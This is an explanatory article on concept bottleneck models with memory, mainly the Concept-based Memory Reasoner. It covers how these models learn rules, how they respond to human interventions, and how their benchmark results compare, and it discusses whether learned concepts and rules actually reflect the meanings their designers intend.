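# Concept-based models with memory, and whether their concepts mean what people intend

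## Concept bottlenecks, memory and the question of meaning

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that first predicts a set of named properties of the input, called concepts, and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. Given a photograph of a fruit, it might predict that "red" and "round" both hold, and from those two values compute the answer "apple". Anyone who wants to know why the answer was "apple" can look at the two values. An ordinary image classifier goes from pixels to "apple" through thousands of unnamed internal numbers.

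Systems for recognising faces and animals were using named attributes as an intermediate step in 2009, before the design had its current name. They became less common when neural networks that learned directly from pixels overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design for modern networks, and the literature has grown quickly since then. *What's in the Bottle* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers, over 80% of which work only with images.

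A few of these models add a memory, a store of separate entries that the model looks up when it predicts and that a person can read. The entries may be logic rules, past human corrections or examples. A person can read a stored rule such as "apple if red and round" and see how the model uses "red", but cannot tell from the rule whether "red" inside the model stands for the colour.

### How the two steps work

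The first part of a CBM is the concept encoder, a neural network g that maps an input x to one number per concept. The task predictor f then maps those numbers to the answer, so the whole model computes ŷ = f(g(x)). *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) treats the numbers as probabilities. In its apple example, an output of 0.8 for "red" means an 80% probability that the object is red.

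The names become attached to the numbers through concept supervision. Each training example has three parts: the photograph, a list of concept labels (red: yes, round: yes) and the correct answer (apple). Training penalises the encoder whenever its outputs differ from the labels. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of doing this:

- In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the labels from the images while the task predictor learns to predict the answer from the true labels. The two parts meet only at test time.
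- In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the task predictor then learns from the encoder's outputs, mistakes included.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising the task error plus λ times the concept error, where λ is a weight that the designer picks.

As λ approaches zero, the joint model becomes an ordinary network. When λ is small, the encoder's output for "red" can therefore depart from the labels wherever that improves the answers.

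The result is scored on task accuracy, which is how often the final answer is right, and concept accuracy, which is how often the predicted concepts match their labels on examples held back from training.

Models also differ in what passes between the two parts. With soft concepts, the task predictor receives the probability itself, say 0.8, while with hard concepts it receives only "true" or "false", usually after a cut at 0.5. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) bases the distinction on what the predictor accepts at test time. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, are stricter and call a model hard only if its two parts were also trained independently. The difference matters because a probability can carry more information than a yes or no, and joint training can lead to leakage,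 where the probability carries information beyond the named concept.

### The recurring datasets

Experiments in this field repeatedly use the same few datasets. The MNIST tasks use images of handwritten digits, with the digits as concepts, and the model must add two digits (MNIST+) or decide whether a coloured digit is even or odd (C-MNIST). CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Researchers usually keep 112 of its 312 attributes, which are those present in at least ten species according to Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2023) in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*. CelebA has more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities labelled with 40 attributes each, or about eight million labels in total (*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, 2014). *CEBaB* (Abraham and D'Oosterlink, 2022) contains short restaurant reviews with ratings for food, noise, ambiance and service,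 and versions that people rewrote to change one of these aspects. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) contains computer-generated scenes whose objects vary in shape, colour, size and material.

The original CUB annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote per species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". The label therefore describes the species, so a crow whose wings are hidden behind a branch still has it.

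On CUB, the independent and sequential models misclassified about 24% of the test birds and the joint model about 20%, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. The bottleneck models' concept error was only about 3%. In the same paper, bottleneck models that graded arthritis from knee x-rays through ten concepts, such as bone spurs, did slightly better than an ordinary network.

### Correcting a concept

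CBMs drew attention mostly for concept interventions, in which a person corrects a predicted concept value and the task predictor recomputes the answer. If the encoder misses "red" because an apple was photographed under blue light, the person sets "red" to true and the answer can change to "apple". *Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives a medical example in which a detector reports dots on unmarked skin, and the user sets that concept to zero before the model predicts whether the patient has melanoma.

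Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the predicted concepts with their true labels. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. On CUB, accuracy did not rise much until they had corrected several groups of related concepts, such as all the wing colours. These figures are optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake.

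Correcting concepts can also make predictions worse. In a joint x-ray model with a very small λ, inserting the true concept values slightly raised the error because the task predictor had adapted to the encoder's own version of each concept. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that jointly trained models with soft concepts still show pronounced dips in accuracy on CUB partway through a series of corrections.

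If an intervention makes the answer worse, the concept may not mean what people intend. An intervention that improves the answer is weaker evidence than it seems that the concept has its intended meaning, because it replaces the encoder's output. It shows that the task predictor responds sensibly to a correct "red", but not what the encoder was responding to when it produced its own value.

### Why the plain model was not enough

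Designers usually keep the task predictor simple so that people can follow it. Knab and colleagues found that linear layers, which add up the concept values with fixed weights, are by far the most common choice. But linear layers fail on some tasks. In the comparison by Debot and colleagues, a CBM with a linear predictor scored 0% on MNIST+, the task of adding two digits.

Suppose, for example, that one output has to recognise a total of 8. The pairs (3, 5) and (5, 3) must score above its threshold, and (3, 3) and (5, 5) must score below it. But a linear score is a weight for the first digit plus a weight for the second, so the scores of the two correct pairs add up to the same amount as the scores of the two wrong ones. No choice of weights can therefore satisfy all four conditions.

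A small neural network as task predictor scored 97% on the same task, but it is opaque. A person can change one concept for one image and see the resulting answer, but cannot state in advance what the network will do with every combination of concepts. A decision tree scored just under 97%, and people can read a tree if it is small. However, the tree and encoder cannot be trained together, because the usual training method passes error signals backwards through the model and cannot pass them through a tree.

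Missing concepts limit accuracy in a different way. If the answer depends only on the concepts, two images with the same concept values must receive the same answer, even if they differ in other ways. When Debot and colleagues removed the concepts for the digits 0 and 1, the neural predictor's accuracy fell from 97% to 73%. On CelebA, where the available concepts do not determine the answer, CBMs stayed near 50% with every predictor tested, while a network without concepts reached 65%.

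One remedy is a side channel, a direct route from input to answer that bypasses the concepts. It recovers accuracy but makes interventions less effective because, as Koh and colleagues point out, the side channel may carry its own information about the concept that the person has just corrected.

*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) proposed a model that gives each concept two vectors (lists of numbers). The concept "red", for example, has one vector for "red is true" and one for "red is false". The model passes on a mixture of the two, weighted by the predicted probability that the concept is true, and a person intervenes by setting that probability to 0 or 1. The additional numbers let the model match the accuracy of the network without concepts on CelebA. Parisini and colleagues object that the design favours accuracy over interpretability, because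 the vectors can hold a lot of information about the answer beyond what the concept's name describes.

### What a memory adds

A memory offers another way out, since it can hold more than a linear layer expresses while keeping its contents in separate pieces. The general scheme is common to many machine-learning systems, and Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, set it out clearly. Each entry n has a key, used for finding it, and a value v_n, which is its content. They compare this to a book, where the index helps a reader find a subject and the pages hold what there is to know about it. A new input produces a query, the system measures how well the query matches each key, and it returns a weighted combination of the values:

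v̂ = Σ α_n v_n

Attention, the method that modern language models use, gives every entry some weight α_n, with disproportionately more for better matches. Nearest-neighbour lookup gives all the weight to the closest entry. This makes it easy to identify the entry responsible for a prediction, but a small change in the query can switch the result to a different entry. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (2015) traces nearest-neighbour memories back to some of the earliest work on neural networks.

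A memory makes a model readable only if its entries are few enough to inspect and take a form that means something to a person. Gershman and colleagues review a proof that any linear layer trained in the standard way is equivalent to a key-value memory of its training inputs and errors, but nobody can understand a network's behaviour by reading through those entries.

Concept-based models store three kinds of entry, and each kind acts at a different point between image and answer.

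The Concept-based Memory Reasoner of Debot and colleagues replaces the task predictor with a memory of logic rules, such as "apple if red and round". A neural network uses attention to select a rule for the input, and the model then evaluates that rule on the predicted concepts. People can inspect the rules before using the model and check, for instance, that none yields "apple" when "blue" is true.

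Steinmann and colleagues observed that a CBM applies a correction to the encoder's output once and then discards it. Their model stores the correction together with the encoder's internal representation of the image that prompted it. When a later image's representation is within a set distance of the stored one, the model applies the same correction, so one person's fix for "red" under blue light can be reused for other apples in the same light.

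Some models use stored examples inside the concept encoder itself. *Neural Concept Binder* (2024) groups unlabelled objects by properties such as colour, stores representative encodings of each group and assigns a new object to the group with the closest stored encoding. In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026), Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues store pieces of images as prototypes, each with a list of concepts. A new piece takes its concepts from the prototypes it most resembles.

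The stored rules show how concepts combine into an answer, the corrections show where people have overruled the encoder, and the examples show what the encoder classifies as "red".

### Readable, accurate and meaningful

The readability of such a model's memory, the accuracy of its concepts and the meaning of those concepts are easy to confuse. Inspecting the memory shows whether a person can read it, and concept accuracy measures how well the concepts agree with their labels. Neither shows whether each concept has its intended meaning, that is, whether it stands for the property that the model's designers had in mind.

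Colamonaco and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "has stripes". They point out that even if every training image is labelled correctly, the encoder may rely on other textures, the background or an artefact that happens to accompany stripes. If all the zebras in a collection stand in tall grass and all the horses stand in stables, an encoder that outputs "has stripes" whenever it detects grass will match every label, including those of held-back photographs from the same collection. Even if the memory contains the readable and true rule "zebra if has stripes and has hooves", the model will classify a horse photographed in a meadow as a zebra. Hard concepts would not prevent this, because a value based on grass rounds to "true" as easily as one based on stripes.

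The founding paper acknowledged in a footnote that a model that has learned a spurious correlation can still achieve high concept accuracy if the validation images are skewed. CUB's species-level labels could cause a similar problem. An encoder that recognises crows by their beaks could score perfectly on "black wings" without using the wings.

Koh and colleagues also cut the CUB birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background, then reshuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the test birds and the CBMs 48 to 50%. Koh and colleagues argue that the CBMs did better because species with different backgrounds share the same concepts, which weakens the tie between a concept and any one background. Even so, concept error was about 7%, roughly double its level on the original photographs. Some of that increase may come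 from the pasted images being harder, but it is what one would expect if the encoders relied partly on the backgrounds.

Without concept labels, there is even less assurance that concepts mean what people intend, because there is nothing to compare them with during training. *Neural Concept Binder* states that concepts learned this way are not guaranteed to match human ones. Correct final answers do not guarantee a match either. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) show in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* that a model can combine high accuracy with poor concepts, a failure called a joint reasoning shortcut. Telling a stripe detector from a grass detector requires either photographs in which stripes and grass occur separately or a view of the image evidence behind the concept.

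## A memory of logic rules: the Concept-based Memory Reasoner

Debot and colleagues' Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR) replaces the usual task predictor with a memory of logic rules. The model learns these rules together with the concept encoder.

### From image to answer

A rule in CMR is a set of conditions joined by "and". In each rule, a concept must be true if its role is positive (P), must be false if its role is negative (N), and has no effect if its role is irrelevant (I). For the concepts red, square and table, in that order, the rule "apple if red and not square" is (P, N, I). The result is "apple" when all the conditions hold and "not apple" when any of them fails. A rule cannot contain "or", so a class with several distinct forms needs several rules. Each class has its own rulebook.

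A prediction takes five steps:

1. The concept encoder computes a probability for each concept from the image.
2. The rule selector, a second neural network, assigns a probability to each stored rule. These probabilities add up to 1.
3. A decoder turns the stored rules into readable form. The memory holds each rule as an embedding (a list of numbers), and for every concept a small network maps that embedding to probabilities for the roles P, N and I. After training, the model keeps only the most likely role.
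4. The task predictor evaluates each rule on the concept probabilities.
5. The model adds up the results, weighting each rule by the selector's probability for it.

The third step does not involve the image, so the rulebook is the same for every input once training ends. CMR uses embeddings because the usual training method needs quantities that it can change by small amounts, whereas a condition in a written rule is either present or absent. Training can shift an embedding gradually until the decoder's most likely role for "square" changes from irrelevant to negative. This lets CMR train its rules and its encoder together, which a CBM with a decision tree cannot do.

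In symbols, with x for the image, c for the concepts, r for the rule and y for the answer, the model is a product of three factors:

p(y, r, c | x) = p(c | x) · p(r | x) · p(y | c, r)

The first factor is the concept encoder, and the second is the rule selector together with the decoder. The last factor is the task predictor, which involves no learning or uncertainty of its own because a rule and the truth values of the concepts logically determine the answer. The image x appears in the first two factors, so it influences the answer through both the concepts and the choice of rule.

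Summing over the stored rules s and multiplying over the concepts i gives the formula that CMR uses to predict:

p(y = 1 | x) = Σ_s p(s | x) · Π_i q_i(s)

Here q_i(s) is the probability that concept i meets its condition in rule s. It equals p(c_i | x) if the concept's role in the rule is positive, 1 − p(c_i | x) if it is negative, and 1 if it is irrelevant.

Suppose the encoder outputs 0.9 for "red", 0.2 for "square" and 0.1 for "table", and the rulebook for "apple" has two rules. Rule 1 is "red and not square", which holds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Rule 2 is "red and table", which holds with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the selector gives rule 1 a weight of 0.8 and rule 2 a weight of 0.2, the probability of "apple" is

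0.8 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.576 + 0.018 = 0.594

and the model answers "apple". With the two weights exchanged, the same concepts and the same rules would give 0.216 and the answer "not apple".

Multiplying the probabilities assumes the concepts are independent given the image. In their experiments, Debot and colleagues used hard concepts, thresholding each probability at 0.5 before evaluating the rules. "Red" then counts as true and the other two concepts as false, so rule 1 holds, rule 2 fails, and the probability of "apple" is the weight of rule 1, 0.8.

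### Learning the rules

Training adjusts the encoder, the selector, the rule embeddings and the decoder at the same time. For each training example with concept labels c and answer y, it maximises

Σ_i log p(c_i | x) + log Σ_s p(s | x) · p(y | c, s)

The first term is ordinary concept supervision, which trains the encoder to match the concept labels. The second trains the rules to lead to the right answer and the selector to give weight to the rules that do.

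During training, each concept's role is probabilistic, so one embedding represents a distribution over possible rules. The addition task has 20 concepts, ten digits for each of two images, which gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible rules. The model does not have to list them, because the concepts' roles are independent given the embedding, and the sum over all rules therefore splits into a product with one factor per concept. The computation per update grows only with the number of concepts times the number of stored rules.

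Different rules can be equally accurate. If every apple that uses a certain rule is red, the rule gives the correct answer whether it requires "red" or ignores it. Debot and colleagues therefore added a term that pushes each rule to resemble the examples that use it. The idea comes from cognitive science, where a prototype is a typical member of a category. The term multiplies one score per concept: 1 if the concept's role in the rule agrees with the example's label, 0.5 if the role is "irrelevant", and 0 if it contradicts the label.

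For an apple that is red, not square and not a table, the rule "red, not square, not table" scores 1. Dropping the last condition lowers the score to 0.5, and a rule with no conditions scores 0.125. "Red and table" scores 0. The rule that matches the example in every respect scores highest, although the shorter rules that also match are just as correct.

The result is different when one rule covers examples that disagree, such as red and green apples. Requiring "red" fails for the green apples and forbidding it fails for the red ones, so "irrelevant" is the only role that works for both. The prototype term alone does not single out this role, because an even split between "positive" and "negative" gets the same score of 0.5 on each apple. But the accuracy term gives "irrelevant" a clearly better score, because a rule with an even split would hold for each apple only half the time. The appendix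 to the CMR paper plots these cases and concludes that either term alone allows undesirable rules, while the two together leave only the desired one.

A rule learned this way describes what its examples have in common, which may include more than what makes the answer correct. If all the apples in the training photographs lay on tables and "table" was one of the labelled concepts, the prototype term would add "table" to the rule. These rules can be long. The rule for the sooty albatross on CUB requires 19 attributes to be present, including a hooked bill, grey wings and a black crown, and the other 93 to be absent.

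The prototype term applies only to examples whose correct answer is "yes". If a rule matched the concepts of a negative example, all its conditions would hold and the model would wrongly answer "apple". For the model to answer "no", the selector has to choose a rule that the example fails. For a photograph of a blue box, it could choose "red and not square", which does not resemble the box. The rulebook therefore contains only patterns of what an apple is, and Debot and colleagues list this restriction to positive explanations among the model's limitations.

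A weight β sets how much correct answers count relative to resemblance. If β is too small, the model can learn rules that are useful only for answering "yes". If β is large, the model is more likely to mark a concept as irrelevant when the encoder often gets that concept wrong. Debot and colleagues used values from 0.1 on digit addition to 30 on CelebA. They also reset the selector to random values every 10 to 40 rounds of training to keep it from continuing to rely on whichever rules were useful early on.

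### A new rule for every input

*Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) introduced an older model, the Deep Concept Reasoner, which also answers with logic rules but stores none. Its neural networks generate a new rule for each input. The model starts from a Concept Embedding Model, so every concept has a truth value and an embedding. For each class, one network uses a concept's embedding to determine whether the concept should appear in the rule as it is or negated, and a second network determines whether the concept is relevant. The model then applies the rule only to the truth values.

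For example, a picture of a banana has the truth values 1, 0 and 1 for the concepts "soft", "round" and "yellow". The networks might mark "soft" as irrelevant, "round" as relevant and negated, and "yellow" as relevant. The rule for this picture is then "banana if yellow and not round", and it holds. The truth values can also lie between 0 and 1. The model then uses fuzzy logic, and Barbiero and colleagues chose the version in which the value of "A and B" is the smaller of the two values.

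Because the networks use embeddings, they can adapt the rule to details that the truth values leave out. Barbiero and colleagues tested this on CelebA by training with one set of facial attributes and testing with a partly different, correlated set. Interpretable models that used only truth values performed close to chance, while the Deep Concept Reasoner still did well.

But a rule produced for one image does not show how the model will treat the next one. Barbiero and colleagues suggest collecting the rules that the model produces for its training data and joining them with "or". For the sum 17 this gives "9 and 8, or 8 and 9", which is correct. They acknowledge that such a summary may not match the model's exact reasoning, and for a new image the networks could produce a rule that is not in the collection. The model therefore has no fixed set of rules that people could check or edit before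 using it.

Debot and Marra (2025) add a second objection in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*. Suppose that five concepts are all true and the correct answer is "yes". The Deep Concept Reasoner could produce a rule that requires all five concepts, only the first two, or none. Each rule gives the right answer, and a person cannot see why the networks produced one rather than another. With a rule that requires none, the networks determine the answer and the concepts have no effect on it.

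CMR's selector is also a neural network, and its choices are just as hard to explain, but it can only choose from a short, fixed list of rules. In what Debot and colleagues call Neural Interpretable Reasoning, a network produces a readable object and a simple procedure executes it. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (2025) develops this scheme in general terms and proposes that a system is interpretable if a user can reliably predict its behaviour. By that standard, CMR and the Deep Concept Reasoner differ considerably. A CMR user who knows the concepts can work out the output of every available rule in advance, leaving only the selector's weights uncertain. A user of the Deep Concept Reasoner has to wait until the network produces the rule. In *Integrating Local and Global Interpretability for Deep Concept-Based Reasoning Models*, Debot and Marra (2024) tried to combine the two approaches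 in one model with two prediction heads, and in preliminary experiments its accuracy was comparable to that of its competitors.

### Accuracy

Debot and colleagues compared CMR with seven other models, training each three times from different random starting points. Four were CBMs with different task predictors: a linear layer, a neural network, a decision tree and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many trees. The others were the Concept Embedding Model, the Deep Concept Reasoner and a neural network without concepts. All the concept-based models used hard concepts, to avoid leakage.

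The average scores, in percent, were as follows:

| Model | MNIST+ | C-MNIST | CUB | CEBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMR | 97.25 | 99.12 | 60.07 | 85.14 |
| CBM, linear layer | 0.00 | 99.07 | 50.60 | 45.15 |
| CBM, neural network | 97.41 | 99.42 | 55.83 | 83.70 |
| CBM, decision tree | 96.73 | 99.44 | 51.83 | 83.15 |
| CBM, XGBoost | 96.73 | 99.44 | 62.97 | 83.80 |
| Concept Embedding Model | 92.44 | 99.32 | 57.03 | 83.30 |
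| Deep Concept Reasoner | 90.70 | 98.99 | 50.00 | 67.30 |
| No concepts | 83.26 | 99.19 | 64.07 | 88.67 |

The scores on MNIST+, C-MNIST and CEBaB are subset accuracies, which count an example as correct only if every output is right. For digit addition, the model must output "yes" for the true sum and "no" for all the others. CMR scores 97.25% on this task and the CBM with a neural predictor scores 97.41%, a difference well within the variation between runs. So replacing an opaque predictor with readable rules made practically no difference to accuracy on a task whose concepts contain everything the answer depends on.

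The low MNIST+ score of the network without concepts is not evidence for rules, because that network learned only from the sums, while the concept-based models also received the identity of every digit. Its results also varied widely between runs.

On CEBaB, the models classify reviews as positive or negative from 12 concepts, such as "food good" and "service unknown". CMR scored highest of the concept-based models, 1.3 points ahead of XGBoost and 3.5 points behind the network without concepts.

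The CUB column needs more caution, and it covers only the first 10 of the 200 species. Each of these makes up about 0.5% of the images, so a model that always answered "no" would be right about 99.5% of the time for any one species. Debot and colleagues therefore used the area under the ROC curve, which measures how often a model ranks a bird of the right species above a bird of another. Guessing scores 50%. CMR scored 60.07%, second to XGBoost among the concept-based models, but no model did well. The encoders may be part of the reason. They worked from the fixed output of an existing image network and got about 14% of the concepts wrong, while Koh and colleagues, who trained on the photographs themselves, got about 3% wrong.

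The comparison also depends on how well each competing model was set up. Barbiero and colleagues report 97.4% for the Deep Concept Reasoner on their own version of digit addition, well above the 90.7% in the table, though the two experiments used different fuzzy logic and supervision.

CMR responded to concept interventions as well as a neural predictor did. When Debot and colleagues replaced all the predicted digits with the true ones, both models reached 100% on MNIST+, compared with 94.7% for the Concept Embedding Model and 94.1% for the Deep Concept Reasoner. CMR's errors on this task therefore came from misread digits, not from its rules.

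### Recovering known rules

High accuracy does not show that the rules are right. Debot and colleagues prove that a selector with three suitable rules can produce any yes-or-no answer regardless of the concepts, so they also checked the rulebooks on two tasks where the correct rules are known.

In digit addition, the correct rulebook has one rule for each of the 100 possible pairs of digits. A rule for the sum 3, for example, requires a 2 in the first image and a 1 in the second, and requires the other 18 digit concepts to be false. CMR had room for 20 rules per sum, twice the most that any sum needs. It found all the correct rules in every run.

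The even-or-odd task of C-MNIST tests whether CMR can leave a concept out of its rules. Each digit is red or green at random, and both colours are among the labelled concepts. In all three runs CMR learned one rule per digit, such as "even if 0", with "red" and "green" marked as irrelevant. The training objective should produce this result, because the same rule covers red and green zeros and so neither colour can be a condition. If every zero in the training data had been red, the same objective would have favoured the rule "even if 0 and red".

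CEBaB has no correct rulebook to compare with, and Debot and colleagues judged the rules by reading them. One rule for a negative review requires, among other conditions, that the food is bad and the service is not good, even if the ambience is not bad. This rule is plausible, but that is much weaker evidence than an exact match with a known rule.

Two choices made the correct rules easier to recover. On MNIST+, the selector received the encoder's concept predictions instead of its internal representation of the images, so it had no other information about the digits. Debot and colleagues also looked at the learned rules as well as accuracy when they chose the rulebook size, the embedding length and β. The experiment shows that CMR can find the correct rules under suitable settings, but it is still unknown how often a user who does not know those rules would arrive at such settings.

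A later experiment suggests that the settings matter a great deal. Debot and Marra trained CMR on digit addition with the prototype term switched off. They then compared its usual answers with those it gave without the selector, when it applied all the rules at once and answered "yes" if any of them held. The correct rulebook would give the same answers either way, because any two digits satisfy exactly one of its 100 rules. Depending on the settings, CMR either added accurately but relied heavily on the selector, or did not need the selector but added badly.

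Debot and Marra solved the problem by training a decision tree on the true concept labels and answers, then inserting its rules into the memory. The model could learn three more rules of its own, and it was then almost perfect with and without the selector. Their training procedure also differed from the original in other ways, so the failure cannot be attributed to the missing prototype term alone. It does show that CMR's design does not guarantee good rules.

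### Adding and editing rules

In an ordinary CBM, a person can correct a concept for one image, while a rulebook also allows corrections that apply to every image. Debot and colleagues describe two ways to intervene on the rules during training. A person can add a rule to the memory, and the selector then learns when to use it, or restrict a concept's role in a learned rule, for instance by forbidding "positive" or forcing "irrelevant".

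They tested the first kind on digit addition, with a memory of at most nine rules per sum. CMR did not find all the correct rules and merged some of them. For the sum 8, one rule ignored the digits 3 and 4 in the first image and 4 and 5 in the second, and required all other digits to be absent. This rule covers 3 + 5 and 4 + 4, but it also holds for 3 + 4 and 4 + 5, which do not add up to 8, so the selector must not choose it for those pairs.

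After the model had trained for 300 rounds, a program compared its rulebook with the correct one. The researchers added all the missing rules except one and trained the model for another 100 rounds. In the example, they added the rule for 3 + 5, and the merged rule became a correct rule for 4 + 4. In all runs, the selector learned to use the new rules, and the faulty rules became the correct ones that were still missing.

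Because of the prototype term, adding one rule can repair another. For 3 + 5, the merged rule has four irrelevant concepts and scores 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, while the added rule matches exactly and scores 1. Training therefore moves the selector's weight for 3 + 5 to the added rule, and only 4 + 4 still uses the merged rule. Both images then always show a 4 when the merged rule is used, so the same term changes the roles of both 4s from irrelevant to positive, and the roles of the 3 and the 5 from irrelevant to negative.

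This test is favourable because the corrections came from a known answer key, were all correct, and left the model with a single gap to fill. A human expert would have to notice that a rule is faulty and know what should replace it. The small memory cannot fully explain the merging. Nine rules are too few for the ten pairs of digits that add up to 9, but the model also merged rules for 3, which has only four pairs. In this experiment the selector received the internal representation of the images, which may have made it easier for the model to predict correctly with imprecise rules.

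In a second test, on a reduced version of CEBaB with six concepts, Debot and colleagues inserted the rules of a decision tree into CMR's memory. When CMR could learn 15 more rules, it was about as accurate as when it had learned all its rules itself. Without any learned rules it was less accurate, but still more accurate than the decision tree. Both models then used the same rules, so CMR's advantage over the tree must have come from its selector.

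Debot and colleagues suggest the second kind of intervention, restricting roles, as a way to remove bias, but their experiments do not include it. If someone made "male" irrelevant in every rule of a model that screens job applicants, the concept would have no effect on whether a rule holds. But the selector would still receive the applicant's photograph and could choose different rules for men and women.

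### What the labels supplied

All the training data for CMR came with complete concept labels. For each pair of images in MNIST+, the model received labels for both digits and their sum. It had to discover how the digits combine, and with 30,000 training examples it saw each of the 100 digit pairs about 300 times. Debot and Marra's decision tree learned usable rules from the labels and sums without any images. CMR's achievement is to learn such rules in a form that can be trained together with a neural encoder. Its rulebook is not evidence that the model discovered the concept of a 3, because people had labelled every 3 in advance.

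As with the stripes and the grass, the rules don't determine what the encoder responds to. This matters less on MNIST+, where a single digit on a plain background offers few other cues, than on the photographs of CUB. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) extends the rule memory to predict most concepts from other concepts, but a neural encoder still has to predict the first few from the image.

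Barbiero and colleagues did try digit addition without concept labels, and the Deep Concept Reasoner scored 97.4%. Systems given the rules of addition from the start scored between 97.2% and 98.0%. This is impressive, since the model had to learn both the digits and the rules from the sums alone. But the sums don't determine which concept stands for which digit. If the model's concepts for 3 and 5 were swapped and the rules changed to match, every sum would still be correct, so someone has to look at the images to find out which concept is the 3.

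## What the readable rules explain and what the rule selector decides

People can read CMR's rules but cannot see why its selector chooses one rule over another. How much this matters depends on the rulebook, because the concepts determine almost every answer with some rulebooks and the selector does with others.

### How three rules allow any answer

Debot and colleagues prove that CMR is a universal binary classifier if its memory has room for at least three rules. In other words, CMR can compute any yes-or-no function of the image that an ordinary neural network can. For the answer "apple", the proof uses these rules:

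1. "Apple" always. Every concept is irrelevant, so the rule has no conditions to fail.
2. "Apple" if every concept is true.
3. "Apple" if every concept is false.

The selector can answer "yes" by choosing rule 1. It can answer "no" by choosing a rule that fails, which is rule 2 if at least one concept is false and rule 3 if all the concepts are true. The selector can therefore produce either answer for any image.

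The appendix to *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* proves the same result for an extension of CMR with only two rules, such as "yes if red" and "yes if not red". For every image, one rule holds and the other fails. The argument also works for CMR.

Suppose a model has these two rules and its selector has learned to recognise apples directly from the pixels. Given a photograph of a green apple, the selector chooses "apple if not red", and the model's explanation is that the object is an apple because it is not red. This describes the calculation correctly but leaves out why the selector chose that rule. Debot and colleagues acknowledge that if CMR learns the three rules in their proof, the selector "simply becomes a proxy for y", where y is the answer. They add that the selector is only as interpretable as the rules it chooses from.

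The theorem assumes that the selector has access to the image. On MNIST+, the selector received only the concept predictions, so it could not treat two images with identical predictions differently.

The selector's choice of rule affects the answer only when some rules in the rulebook hold for a given set of concept values and others fail. If all of them hold, the answer is "yes" whichever rule the selector chooses, and if none hold, the answer is "no". With the rules from the proof, the choice affects the answer for every image.

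The correct rulebook for the sum 8 leaves the selector much less to decide. Two digits that do not add up to 8 satisfy none of its nine rules, so the answer has to be "no". The digits 3 and 5 satisfy exactly one rule, and the model answers "yes" only if the selector chooses it. A bad selector could therefore make the model miss sums of 8, but it could not make the model answer "yes" to any other sum if the digits are read correctly.

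### Accuracy when concepts are missing

If the selector can supply information that the concepts lack, CMR should remain accurate when some concepts are missing. Debot and colleagues ran an MNIST+ test without the concepts for the digits 0 and 1. CMR still scored 94.65%, while the CBM with a neural predictor fell to 72.51% and the one with a decision tree to 77.63%. The Concept Embedding Model and the Deep Concept Reasoner, which also use information beyond the concepts, scored 92.94% and 92.24%.

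A model that used only the remaining concepts could not score this high. In both 3 + 0 and 3 + 1, the only concept that applies is the 3, so the model must give the same answer to both. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 64 contain neither a 0 nor a 1, and the model can get all of them right. It can get half of the 32 pairs with exactly one of these digits right. For the last four pairs, its best guess is a sum of 1, which is right twice. If all digits are equally common, the highest possible score is 82%.

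CMR scored more than 12 points above that limit. The extra information must have come through the selector, which in this experiment received the network's internal representation of the images. The encoder cannot have passed it on by using wrong concept values as a code for the missing digits, because CMR's concept predictions were 99.73% accurate.

CMR learned the same rule for the sum 3 and the sum 4, which requires a 3 in one image and none of the other listed digits. This rule holds for both 3 + 0 and 3 + 1, and the concepts are the same in both cases, so only the selector distinguishes the 0 from the 1. When the images show 3 + 1, the selector has to choose the shared rule for the sum 4 and, for the sum 3, a rule that fails, such as one that requires a 2. When they show 3 + 0, it has to do the reverse.

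Other rules in this rulebook make no sense as arithmetic. For example, one rule for the sum 0 requires a 3 and a 5. Debot and colleagues explain that CMR learned some arbitrary rules for the sums 0 and 1 so that it could answer "no". The selector uses such a rule because the rule fails, which produces that answer. Anyone who read the rule as a reason for the sum being 0 would wrongly conclude that 3 + 5 = 0.

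In the CelebA experiment, the models had to predict whether a person has wavy hair, has black hair and is male. With all 37 remaining attributes as concepts, CMR scored 63.17%, about 2 points below the network without concepts and well above the CBMs. As Debot and colleagues reduced the number of concepts to 24, 12 and then 1, CMR's accuracy stayed high, while the accuracy of the models with a strict bottleneck fell sharply.

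The last concept left was "5 o'clock shadow", or stubble. A single concept allows only three rules, "always", "if stubble" and "if not stubble", and CMR learned all three for each task. These are the rules from the universality proof, and Debot and colleagues acknowledge that they are not meaningful. Stubble is little help in predicting whether someone's hair is wavy, so the selector must have supplied most of the information about hair.

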